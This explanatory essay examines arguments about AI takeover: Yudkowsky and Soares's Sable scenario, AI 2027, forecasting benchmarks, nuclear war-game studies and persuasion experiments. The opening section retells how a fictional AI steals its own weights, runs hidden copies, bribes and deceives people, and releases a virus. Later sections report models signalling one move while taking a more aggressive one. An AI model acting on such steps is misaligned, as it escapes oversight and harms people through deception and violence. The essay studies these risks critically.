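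Galvanic then releases Sable to corporate customers. Sable's copies coordinate, steal the file containing the trained model, and obtain 2,000 specialised chips so they can run it unobserved. Persuasion becomes important in the following months. The copies befriend isolated people, run social media accounts through human proxies, influence lobbyists and bribe researchers for access to laboratories. They pose as freelancers, using AI-generated video in job interviews. A human go-between sets up advanced robots in a barn.

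But Sable gains control of the economy because people are desperate enough to cooperate, not because it persuades them. It designs a cancer-causing virus that spreads around the world. Humanity then devotes all its specialised AI chips to running Sable's public version, which designs a personal cure for each patient. Within six months a tenth of the population has died, and the shortage of workers ends all resistance to automation.

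Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* that they wanted an especially slow and comprehensible scenario, since a faster one would have felt less plausible in fiction. Galvanic could have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and the story could have jumped from its first chapter to its last. Nearly all the befriending and bribing happens in the chapter between them, so in their view an AI might reach the same end with hardly any persuasion.

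The blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, dislikes the Sable story for a related reason. His *Book Review* (2025) calls it a tale of wild twists, each of which gives readers a chance to say that it sounds crazy. He suspects that the story is still aimed at critics from 2005, who thought people would be too sensible to hand an AI the economy. Alexander expects people to hand over control gradually because it makes economic sense. He is comparing the book with a story he worked on, but the two stories do differ. Sable mostly has to deceive people to gain control, while Agent-5 gains much of its control by being useful.

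The two stories also make different assumptions about rivals. In *More Was Possible*, Collier objects that the Sable plot needs one AI to very suddenly become far more capable than everything else, and that the book barely defends this idea. If AIs improved gradually, people would have more chances to catch an early attempt at manipulation, and other AIs might help them. She reports that Yudkowsky denies that his argument depends on a sudden jump. In *AI 2027*, AI improves more slowly, but one company still dominates in the United States. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) revises that assumption in a new scenario where two American competitors are only a month behind OpenBrain.

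### Why storytellers keep choosing this pair

One reason is that a character without a body needs people to do physical tasks for it. A real AI without a body has the same need. Daily Friend (2026) describes RentAHuman, a marketplace that the software engineer Alexander Liteplo and his co-founder Patricia Tani launched in February 2026 so that AI agents could hire people for physical tasks. However, an AI that can pay people for these tasks may not need to be very persuasive.

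Another reason is that dialogue lets an audience see that a machine is intelligent. A brilliant investment plan or a new method of designing proteins is hard to film, but anyone can follow a conversation in which the machine is always one step ahead. This reason is purely dramatic, since an AI could be a superb strategist without ever holding an interesting conversation.

Human writers can't produce a plan or a speech that is beyond any human. Instead, they decide that the plan works and that the listener gives in. In *Ex Machina*, Caleb helps Ava because Garland wrote him that way, so the film doesn't show how many real programmers would have refused.

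Finally, a hidden plan gives the AI's talk a purpose. A routine fault report from HAL becomes suspenseful when the audience suspects that HAL is lying. The suspense belongs to the drama, but any real AI whose aims people would reject would have a motive for secrecy, as the AI in Bostrom's takeover scenario does. Whether real AI systems have such aims is a separate question.

Films distort how persuasion works because they need a scene in which somebody gives in, so they tend to squeeze it into one decisive conversation, or a few. Ava wins Caleb over in about a week. *AI 2027* is closer to how people usually come to depend on something. Officials find Agent-5's advice useful day after day, until losing it would feel like working without a laptop and being abandoned by a best friend. No single request is large enough to refuse. Someone who has learned from films to watch for a sinister speech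 might not notice this growing dependence.

Fiction also tends to make persuasion look too easy by giving the decision to one susceptible person. A real decision to connect an AI to a weapons system would normally involve many people, some of them hostile to the idea. Stories can understate the danger too, because audiences like a fight that people can win. Bostrom has asked when anyone last saw a film in which humankind suddenly goes extinct without warning.

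### Whether any of this is evidence

Yudkowsky himself made the best-known case against arguing from stories, eighteen years before the Sable book. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), he complains that people who hear about advanced AI immediately bring up *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*. They treat the films like cases from history, even though they don't believe the films are true. Nesov, Ravid and steven0461 write in *Generalization From Fictional Evidence* that he had used that phrase since a 2003 talk.

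His main point is that stories leave out probabilities. He illustrates this with a parody in which the weapon a hero takes into an alien spacecraft is a titanium sword with 30 per cent probability, a crowbar with 20 per cent and a black discus with 45 per cent. A real storyteller has to choose one weapon, and makes hundreds of similar choices. The reader then gives the combination a short name, such as "the Matrix scenario", and asks whether it will happen.

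Yudkowsky puts this in terms of bits of evidence, where each bit doubles the odds in favour of a claim. Suppose a very detailed scenario starts with odds of 1 to 2¹⁰⁰, or roughly one in a million million million million million. It takes 98 bits to raise the odds to 1 to 4, and only seven more to reach 32 to 1 in favour. Nearly all the evidence is therefore needed to justify considering that scenario instead of countless others, and someone who starts from a film considers it without that evidence.

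Yudkowsky admits to making the mistake himself. In a discussion of whether linking brains to computers would make people more intelligent, somebody cited a Vernor Vinge character who had such a link and did not seem very powerful. Yudkowsky objected that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised that he was defending the record of a fictional person. He concluded that the issue had to be "argued in its own right".

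The objection applies to the warning scenarios too, though in different ways. According to SuperSummary, Yudkowsky and Soares call the details of the Sable story illustrations and offer only its ending as a prediction. They compare humanity with someone playing the chess program Stockfish, who can't predict its moves but can predict losing. This technically follows the 2007 essay, but the essay also warns that a vivid story can sway people who don't believe it, and a story about cancer and robots is vivid. The chess comparison also assumes what the argument has to show. People know that Stockfish wins from its record over a great many games, and there is no such record of contests between AI and humanity.

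*AI 2027* has a better claim to count as evidence, because its authors were trying to forecast. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, and one of them had written a partly successful scenario in 2021. The 2007 essay allows that an author's choice can carry some weight if it reflects the author's best forecast. But the story doesn't show how uncertain the forecast was. At publication, 2027 was the authors' most likely year for artificial general intelligence, but their median estimates ranged from 2028 to 2035, as a note to *AI 2027* explains. They moved that information to the foreword in November 2025 to prevent misunderstandings. They also write that from about the committee's vote onwards they are guessing, as if predicting the moves of a much better chess player. Agent-5 does all its persuading after that point, so the forecast is weakest where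 it would bear on premise 2, that an AI can get people to act as it wishes.

Defenders of the worry can reply that the argument does not depend on the stories, because its premises can be tested. Researchers can measure how often people change their minds after talking to an AI, pit AI systems against skilled negotiators, and observe which decisions officials leave to AI. An idea's appearance in fiction is no reason to believe or dismiss it. H. G. Wells wrote about atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, and physicists later settled by experiment whether they were possible.

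The reply works better for some premises than for others. Premise 5 is about whether the world's institutions would stop a superhuman AI. No experiment can show this directly, so people who want to think about it in detail use scenarios. A scenario can be useful if readers treat it as a list of steps to check. Someone who finds *AI 2027* unconvincing can point to the 6–4 vote, or to generals who let an AI run an arms race, and explain why real people would act differently.

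Stories may also affect AI more directly, because language models learn from text that includes a great deal of science fiction. *AI 2027* suggests that this is why the genre's tropes sometimes appear in the behaviour of real systems. If this is right, stories about scheming computers could make real systems slightly more likely to scheme, though the stories are still not evidence that computers scheme.

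## Whether superhuman skill in games carries over to strategy in the world

The most familiar evidence for Premise 1, that an AI can surpass people at a strategic skill that matters in the world, comes from chess and Go. Stafford reports in *Superhuman intelligence already exists* that the highest chess rating any person has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2882, and that the best programs are rated above 3600. Under the Elo system used for these ratings, a player rated D points below an opponent should score an average of 1/(1 + 10^(D/400)) points per game, counting a win as one point and a draw as half. A player rated 2882 should therefore score about 1.6 points in a hundred games against a program rated 3600, which is 718 points higher. This figure is rough, because programs earn their ratings mostly against other programs, but it gives an idea of how far ahead they are.

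Whether an AI could get that far ahead in politics, business or war depends partly on what made chess and Go so easy for machines to master.

### What the games provide

Chess and Go have fixed rules, a limited number of legal moves in each position, and a clear result at the end. Both players can see the whole board. A program can also practise for as long as its owner pays for the computing. AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo, learned by playing against itself. It then won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol, according to a Quanta Magazine article quoted by Mind Matters (2021).

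Someone planning a political career has none of the advantages that help AI master games. Opponents can change the election law, or hold back a scandal until the last week. The next election may be years away, and nobody can replay a lost one to see whether a different slogan would have worked. The computer scientists Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), point out that success and failure can be hard to tell apart even in hindsight, citing Jack Welch, the former head of General Electric, as an example.

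Barak and Edelman also explain why practice is much harder outside games. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and adjusts according to the reward it gets. If the reward comes only at the end and each step carries some risk of a dead end, the chance of reaching the reward shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. With a 5 per cent risk at each step, a program finishes a ten-step task 60 per cent of the time but a hundred-step task only 0.6 per cent of the time, or about once in 170 attempts. A chess program can fail millions of times and go back to any position to try another move, but a company can't launch the same product 170 times.

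*AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), compares how AlphaZero and self-driving cars improved. AlphaZero, a more general successor to AlphaGo Zero, got good at its games after a few hours of self-play. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software let them drive in more realistic conditions, and the data from those drives improved the software again. This took more than two decades because safety limited how fast companies could expand their testing.

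Machines can excel at a task that lacks some of these features. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) mentions superhuman play at a version of the board game Diplomacy without communication, where players choose their moves in secret. The differences between games and the world therefore explain why progress outside games is slower, but they don't show that it must stop at the human level.

### The argument from irreducible error

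Narayanan and Kapoor separately argue that AI performance will often stop near the level of trained people, because many important tasks leave little room for anyone to do better. They accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely.

In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor begin by rejecting the idea of a single scale of intelligence with mice near the bottom, people further up and AI far above. They write that power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, is what matters, and that people owe theirs to their tools. Since AI is one of those tools, they argue that an AI should be compared with people who also have AI. They think there is no useful sense in which the AI is more intelligent than those people.

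They then consider where human limitations are a serious disadvantage, and their main example is speed. Fast calculation matters so much in chess that a person working with a chess program can hardly do better than accept its moves. Most tasks don't require such speed. For the few that do, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, people build narrow automatic tools for the fast parts and keep control of the overall system.

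Narayanan and Kapoor expect a high irreducible error both in forecasting world events and in persuading people to act against their own interests. Irreducible error is the part of an outcome that chance decides and no skill can predict. If a biased coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, a superintelligence that knew only the bias could not improve on a forecast of 60 per cent. A person who has watched enough tosses to estimate 58 per cent is already so close that the remaining error hardly matters.

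In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly when the humans work in teams, and especially when those teams have simple automated tools. They admit that the prediction needs to be more precise, because they are unsure how much to allow for minor human weaknesses such as poor calibration. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70 per cent chance, they happen 70 per cent of the time.

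The argument claims both that chance limits forecasting and that people are already close to that limit. The first claim is certainly true, but the second needs separate evidence. Until recently, the best human forecasters had nobody better to compare themselves with. Chess masters before computers were in the same position, and could not have known that it was possible to play 700 rating points better than they did.

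### How rare high ceilings are

The prediction rests on a more general view. Narayanan and Kapoor expect relatively few real-world cognitive tasks to have a high skill ceiling. A task has a high ceiling if it is possible to perform far better at it than the best person does. Chess has a very high ceiling, while noughts and crosses has a low one because a careful child can already force a draw against any opponent.

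Scott Alexander generally disagrees with them, but he wrote in July 2026 that he could not find a decisive refutation of their prediction about forecasting. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, on Astral Codex Ten, he names chess, Go and protein folding as the limited domains where AI had vastly surpassed people. Protein folding, which means working out a protein's shape, has no opponent and little to do with strategy.

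Predicting corporate earnings is closer to the kind of forecasting a strategist needs. Roberts (2026), in *I tested an AI startup that claimed it could beat Wall Street*, compared forecasts by the start-up Samaya with Wall Street's estimates, and the AI's were more accurate 40 times out of 50. This result would be extremely unlikely if the two were equally good. Professional analysts have strong reasons to be accurate, but their forecasts could apparently still be improved. However, companies often report earnings slightly above analysts' estimates, so a program could win many such comparisons just by guessing a little higher, which would be a real improvement but wouldn't show deep insight.

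### AI against the best forecasters

Forecasting is a useful test case because it lies between games and the world. The events are real and involve much chance, but each question has a clear answer and each forecast can be scored.

The forecasting website Metaculus runs a tournament called the Metaculus Cup, in which people and AI systems answer about fifty questions a season, such as who will win an election in Nepal. In spring 2026, people took the first two places and an AI from the company Preseen came third. Metaculus users then put the chance of an AI winning the summer Cup at 15 per cent. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) shows that by 20 August an AI was leading with 661 points to the best human's 621. De Neufville, who has worked with Preseen, had written a year earlier that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. AI systems finished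 first and second when the Cup ended in September. AFP reported in October that no AI had won the Cup before.

Luck can strongly affect rankings based on fifty questions. Of the people who finished in the top ten in spring, only two were in the top ten partway through the summer. Metaculus also runs a more careful comparison, in which a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI systems, or bots, answer the same questions. Metaculus chooses the bots by their results on other questions, so a bot can't be chosen because it was lucky on the shared ones. In the spring 2026 round, the professionals had three days for each question and could see and discuss each other's forecasts, which meets Narayanan and Kapoor's condition that people work as a team.

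For a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score is

100 × ln(b/p)

where b and p are the probabilities that the bots and the professionals gave to what actually happened, and ln is the natural logarithm. A negative score means that the professionals did better. Suppose the professionals give an event an 80 per cent chance and the bots give it 70. If it happens, the bots score 100 × ln(0.7/0.8), which is −13.4. If it doesn't, they score 100 × ln(0.3/0.2), or +40.5, because they left more room for a surprise. If 80 per cent was exactly right, the bots will lose an average of 2.6 points per question.

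*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) lists the bot team's average score for each round. The last column below converts that score into a probability for an outcome that the professionals gave a 70 per cent chance.

| Round | Bots' average score per question | Bots' probability where professionals gave 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 62.5% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 64.0% |
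| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 58.6% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | 57.3% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 69.1% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 69.8% |

The summer gap of 0.26 points is a statistical tie. Wilson gives a p-value of 0.935, which means that if the two teams were equally good, luck alone would produce a gap at least this large about 94 per cent of the time. That p-value implies a margin of error of roughly six points in either direction, so the bots could have been a few points better or worse than the professionals.

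Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot, but professionals took only six of the top ten places, down from nine in spring. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, far worse than the team of ten bots.

### Doubts about the human side of the comparison

A second benchmark, ForecastBench, gave a similar result in July 2026. It compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who have an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, reports in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. One of them, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions taken from prediction platforms. The institute considers the overall results more consistent with parity than with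 AI being ahead. It acknowledges that it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has relied on statistical extrapolation since then.

In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects to the comparison. The superforecasters in the 2024 sample mostly worked alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although randomised trials have found that teams do better than individuals. Many of the questions, such as whether Lionel Messi would score more World Cup goals than Cristiano Ronaldo, were also unlike those that clients bring.

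Good Judgment's most serious charge is that AI forecasters copy prediction markets. In earlier results, forecasts by the model GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had been shown, where 1 is a perfect correlation. A system that repeats market prices can appear to forecast very well without adding any information. The company cites a *Financial Times* test on American interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system relied heavily on market trackers and did no better than the market. Before the September 2025 rate cut, superforecasters kept the probability of a cut at 100 per cent, while the market's estimate stayed in the low 90s.

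These objections apply less to Metaculus, whose professionals answer current questions and can confer with each other. Good Judgment praises Metaculus for keeping its comparison with humans up to date, and says that the professionals led "by a large margin" in every round. That was fair for the rounds up to mid-2025, but not for the two in 2026.

Good Judgment's point about teams also somewhat weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. If teams reliably beat trained individuals, trained individuals are not at the limit. The limit might still be just above the best teams, but the trials don't show that it is.

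### What a tie means for the prediction

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has held so far, since AI has only tied with human forecasters and not meaningfully outperformed them. But people who expect AI to surpass them also expected a tie on the way. If AI reaches the level of the best human forecasters and then stops improving, Alexander will take that as support for Narayanan and Kapoor. If it keeps improving, he thinks people should worry that it will also surpass humans at other skills. He expected to have a good idea of the answer within a year and a decisive answer within two.

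The scores so far fit either outcome. The bots fell further behind between late 2024 and mid-2025, even as AI models were improving, and then almost closed the gap within a year. The small gain from spring to summer 2026 may be only noise (p = 0.784). Scores could be starting to plateau, or the interval could be too short to show much change.

The score also cannot show how close either team is to the limit of accuracy, because it measures only the distance between them. The size of their disagreements gives a clue, since two teams at the limit with the same information would give nearly the same probabilities. A rough calculation from the margin of error in spring, treating every question as yes-or-no, suggests that they typically disagreed about as much as forecasters who say 80 and 72 per cent. With a gap of that size, if one team was exactly right, the other was losing less than two points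 per question. This slightly supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view. However, the comparison would not reveal mistakes that both teams shared, and a much better forecaster would gain most by avoiding those.

The prediction's wording could also make it hard to test. If bots start to win by a few points because they are better calibrated, Narayanan and Kapoor could call this one of the minor human weaknesses they meant to allow for, and critics could reply that poor calibration is a failure of forecasting like any other. The prediction would be clearer if it named a margin, such as five points per question over several rounds. It is also about geopolitics, while the Metaculus rounds include questions on sport, business and technology as well.

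AI forecasts are cheaper than human ones, which is an advantage even if they are no more accurate. Alexander paid $8 for a forecast of whether an effort to end respiratory infections would halve the number of colds by 2040. It took five minutes and drew on 212 sources. Human superforecasters would take weeks and charge thousands of dollars. One developer told him that an AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. By then it had taken most of the easy money, and other people's AIs had begun to compete for the rest. Alexander suggests that it succeeded partly by searching hundreds of markets a week for mispriced bets. A planner that can afford thousands of forecasts has a strategic advantage over one that can afford three of the same quality.

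### From predicting events to changing them

Forecasting tournaments do not test the main thing that makes a skill strategic, which is handling an opponent who responds. An election in Nepal, for example, does not respond to the forecaster. Shevlane and colleagues suggested forecasting as one sign of political strategy, which is a weaker claim than that the two are the same.

A planner mainly needs conditional forecasts, which estimate what will happen if somebody takes a particular action. Alexander wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (November 2026) that AI forecasters equaled or beat the best people on traditional questions, but he listed conditional forecasts first among the remaining challenges. His example is how a Democratic election victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Such questions are hard to score because only one of the alternatives happens, so if the Democrats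 lose, nobody finds out what the market would have done had they won.

Barak and Edelman argue that superior intelligence helps less the further ahead one plans. They compare strategy with weather forecasting, where an elaborate computer model easily beats a simple rule over a few days. Its advantage shrinks as the forecast reaches further ahead, until it does no better than the seasonal average. They think companies and countries are similarly chaotic, because their many members are hard to predict and react to one another. A very long plan full of moves and countermoves, which they call "three-dimensional chess", would fail for an AI as it does for a person.

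Barak and Edelman apply this to a contest between two firms. A human chief executive runs one with AI engineers and advisers, and AI runs the other entirely. The human executive can use AI for any work that people can judge on its own merits, such as a bridge design, a piece of software or a recommendation with a measurable benefit. The second firm gains an advantage only if its AI chief executive can find long-term strategies that nobody can check in advance. Barak and Edelman doubt that such strategies would be much better, or that a sensible board would trust them blindly. They argue that AI systems with long-term goals could take control from people only if they were far more useful in several key areas than AI with only short-term goals. Otherwise, people could use the short-term systems to defend themselves.

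Some people who doubt that superhuman skill in games carries over to strategy in the world cite the scores of Swedish men on the army's entrance tests. Doctors averaged about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, while chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees averaged 0.85 and mayors 0.6. If fast information processing were the key to leadership, they argue, leaders should come from the top 0.1 per cent, about three standard deviations above the mean. This is weak evidence about AI. Medical schools select students by academic ability, while voters and boards also care about ambition, connections and charm. In the same data, executives of larger companies scored higher than those of smaller ones, which suggests that ability helps somewhat in bigger jobs. The tests also compare people only with other people, so we can infer little from them about a system far outside the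 human range.

One reader commented under the essay that an AI needs to find only one long-term strategy that works, so Barak and Edelman would have to show that every such strategy fails. This shifts the burden of proof too far, since anyone could make the same argument about magic, but it does identify a gap between the general tendency the essay describes and its confident title. Another reader objected to classing scientists' work as short-term and politicians' as long-term. The mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined a route to the Poincaré conjecture long before Grigori Perelman completed the proof, while many politicians plan only as far as the next election.

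A more direct reply is that a strategist can pursue a distant goal without foreseeing everything. A government can aim to win a war in five years while planning in detail only for the next month, changing the plan as events unfold. If an AI is better than people over short periods, it can gain an advantage repeatedly, and money or influence from one period carries over to the next. Chaos would defeat a fixed ten-year plan but not one that is revised along the way. Barak and Edelman's best answer is that people with AI assistance could revise their plans just as well. Their argument then depends on who has access to good AI and whether the AI assisting people is trustworthy.

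### War games and crisis simulations

In Payne's study, language models faced opponents that responded to their moves. In each match, two models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, all since replaced by newer ones. Each played six matches against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 matches and 329 turns.

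On every turn, each model assessed the situation and predicted the other side's next move. It then publicly signaled what it intended to do and privately chose an action, which didn't have to match the signal. The thirty possible actions ran from complete surrender to full nuclear war, and both sides moved at the same time. Occasionally the simulation replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the side that made the move learned that it was an accident.

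Excluding matches between copies of the same model, Claude won eight and lost four, GPT-5.2 won six and lost six, and Gemini won four and lost eight. Claude won all six of its matches without a deadline but only two of six with one, while GPT-5.2 lost all four of its matches without a deadline but won six of eight with one. Payne cautions that the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed to the change.

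Some of the play was cunning. When the stakes were low, Claude did what it had announced 84 per cent of the time, but at the middle levels of escalation, 70 per cent of its actions were more aggressive than its signals. Its opponents had access to a record of this behaviour but failed to adapt. They also made bad mistakes. In one match, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2's habit of "crying wolf" might hide a real strike, predicted that GPT-5.2 would hold back anyway, and lost to a nuclear attack that same turn.

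The models also rarely backed down. None of them chose any of the eight kinds of concession available in the tournament. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. When one side made a nuclear threat or attack, the other reduced its aggression only 25 per cent of the time.

A model's record against other models is weak evidence of how it would fare against people. Each match had to have a winner, so Claude could have won the same eight matches even if all three models were poor strategists. Its opponents also never conceded, whereas human leaders sometimes do. In the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, for example, the Soviet Union withdrew its missiles from Cuba, and the United States privately agreed to remove its own from Turkey. A model that has faced only opponents that never concede has had no chance to show whether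 it can negotiate such a bargain. Models may also be easier to predict than people. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) summarises research in which more capable models behaved more deterministically, and a trick that works against a predictable opponent may fail against a person.

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models directly with people in four simulations of real crises. Over several rounds, the models chose from a fixed set of actions and explained their choices. They chose much as people did at first, but diverged in later rounds. Their explanations stressed stability and cooperation and contained little reasoning about how to defeat an adversary. This contrasts with the ruthlessness in Payne's matches and suggests that the design of a simulation strongly affects how aggressive a model appears.

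Payne also describes a 2024 experiment by Max Lamparth and colleagues on a crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts, and the wording of the scenario easily swayed them. They also failed to account properly for differences between opponents, a serious weakness in a strategist. Both comparisons measured how closely models' choices resembled those of people facing the same crisis. This is a poor measure of strategic skill, because a superhuman strategist would also choose differently from the experts.

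## How well AI persuades people in experiments

Premise 2, that an AI can get people to act as it wishes often enough, is easier to test than premise 1 because researchers can pay people to talk to a chatbot and measure what changes. Most of these experiments measure opinions. A few measure whether people sign a petition or donate money, which is closer to what the premise requires.

### How a persuasion experiment works

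A participant reads a statement, such as one about a government policy, and rates their agreement with it from 0 to 100. Software then randomly assigns them to a text conversation with a persuader who argues for the statement or to a control group, whose members chat about something unrelated. Afterwards, everyone rates the statement again. The attitude shift is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings.

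The control group is necessary because people may change their answers just from having ten minutes to think. Suppose both groups start at an average of 50, and the group that heard the arguments finishes at 57 while the control group finishes at 52. The attitude shift is the difference between 57 and 52, which is five points.

An average shift of five points doesn't show how many people changed sides. Everyone may have moved five points, or one person in ten may have moved fifty while the rest stayed where they were. A move from 20 to 25 leaves someone firmly against the policy, but a move from 48 to 53 takes them across the midpoint. A campaign that wants votes needs to know how many people crossed it.

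Most of the participants in the experiments below came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They had agreed to have the conversation, so the results show how well an AI can persuade people once it has their attention, which is harder to get in ordinary life.

### AI against amateurs, champions and professionals

Studies of earlier models suggest that AI and people were about equally persuasive on average. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies, with 17,422 participants, that compared AI directly with people. The overall difference was 0.02 standard deviations, indistinguishable from zero. But results varied between studies far more than chance would explain, and none of the studies used a model newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In seven of the twelve comparisons, the AI wrote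 a single message instead of holding a conversation, so those comparisons provide little evidence about live dialogue, which is more persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a conversation with GPT-4o shifted attitudes 41 per cent more than a 200-word message written by the same model. For GPT-4.5, the difference was 52 per cent.

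The clearest evidence that AI has since become more persuasive than people comes from four experiments on expert persuaders, which Hackenburg and colleagues ran between October 2025 and May 2026. All four were preregistered, meaning the researchers published their plans before collecting any data. The experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The AI systems included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, both since replaced by newer models. In the first three experiments, each conversation was about one of ten British policy proposals and typically lasted 14 minutes. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

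The weakest human opponents were 132 ordinary Prolific workers, and the AI shifted attitudes 8.2 points more than they did. To find better amateurs, the researchers held a three-week tournament in which 1,154 people competed to change strangers' minds. They invited roughly the top tenth to compete against the AI, and its lead fell to 5.6 points.

The study also included 56 elite debaters, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. Four were world champions. The debaters voted on which policies to argue about, had three weeks' notice, and each did about eight hours of paid research. The most persuasive could win £1,000. AI was still more persuasive than the debaters by 4.6 points.

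Debaters train to win arguments in front of judges, so the third experiment tested AI against 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. A typical canvasser had held about 10,000 conversations trying to persuade strangers. AI beat them by 5.9 points.

| Human persuaders | Attitude shift they produced | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Prolific workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
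| Best amateurs from the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Even the most persuasive person in the first two experiments, a coached debater, scored an estimated 4.0 points below the AI. AI was also better at winning over opponents. Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human, depending on the group.

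On this evidence, AI is superhuman at changing a stranger's opinion of a policy in a short text conversation. The researchers caution that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better than the people they tested, as might a friend or doctor the listener already trusts. People may also be more persuasive face to face, though recent studies have found only small gains from adding video.

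In *This House Debates AI* (2026), a language model competed against human experts in Oxford-style debates judged by independent raters. The model won 51.2 per cent of its debates and ranked sixth out of 21 debaters. Raters scored it higher than the humans for clarity and confidence but found it about as convincing.

### When the AI has to write at human speed

After losing to the AI, 43 of the debaters came back for coaching. Over two four-hour sessions they could chat with the AI, read its instructions and see how far each of their own conversations had shifted the other person. They could also look up what the AI would have written at any point in their place. Afterwards they wrote messages that were 19 per cent longer and made 54 per cent more factual claims per conversation. Their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, an increase that could easily be due to chance. When the researchers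 analysed each experiment separately, AI's lead was 6.0 points before the coaching and 4.1 after it. (The 4.6 in the table comes from pooling the experiments.)

Slowing the AI down and shortening its messages had a much larger effect. In the first experiment, the debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. In some conversations, the researchers then limited the AI to messages of human length and made it wait about 92 seconds before each reply. Its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points.

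Per word, then, the AI argued about as well as a well-prepared champion, and it won by writing more than five times as much in each reply. Text conversation therefore appears to be one of the speed-dependent tasks that Narayanan and Kapoor treat as exceptions. Their prediction about persuasion concerns getting people to act against their own interests, which these experiments did not test.

The rules may also have slowed the human persuaders. To keep out AI-generated text, the researchers disabled copying and pasting, and human persuaders could not start typing until the other person had replied. A debater who had done eight hours of research had to retype every fact in each conversation. Campaign staff who could paste in prepared answers might lose to the AI by a smaller margin.

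### Many facts, delivered quickly

Longer messages leave room for more facts. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the slowed AI about 12. Across all the groups of humans and AI systems in the first two experiments, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in attitude shifts. Once Hackenburg and colleagues adjusted for the number of claims, they could no longer detect a difference between AI and people.

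Participants' ratings fit this explanation. Slowing the AI lowered their ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned by about 12 points out of 100. Their ratings of how enjoyable the conversation was and how well they felt understood fell only about half as much.

It is less clear why making more claims persuades people. Each claim may add a little, a longer list may be more likely to contain the argument that matters to a particular listener, or people may take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. The data can't separate these possibilities.

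The 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues had already suggested that AI persuades people by giving them information. It was much larger, with 76,977 British participants, 19 models and 707 political issues. The researchers randomly gave each AI one of eight instructions. Those told only to be as persuasive as possible shifted attitudes by 8.3 points, and those told to concentrate on facts and evidence shifted them by 10.6. Some techniques from the psychology of persuasion did worse than the plain instruction, including moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, in which the persuader asks about the listener's experiences and listens without judging. Comparing the eight instructions, the researchers estimated that each additional claim the AI made went with an extra 0.3 points.

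UBC Science's *Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (2025) describes a smaller experiment in which GPT-4 also wrote more than the human persuaders, with eight sentences for every two of theirs. It gave practical help too, such as naming vegan brands. The humans were better at asking questions.

Telling a model to use facts does not always make it more persuasive. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) gave four models the same fact-based instruction that the 2025 study had used. Three became slightly more persuasive, but GPT-4.1 became much less so, raising the share of people who took its side by 12.7 percentage points with the instruction and 17.1 without it. The instruction may therefore replace a better approach that a model would use on its own.

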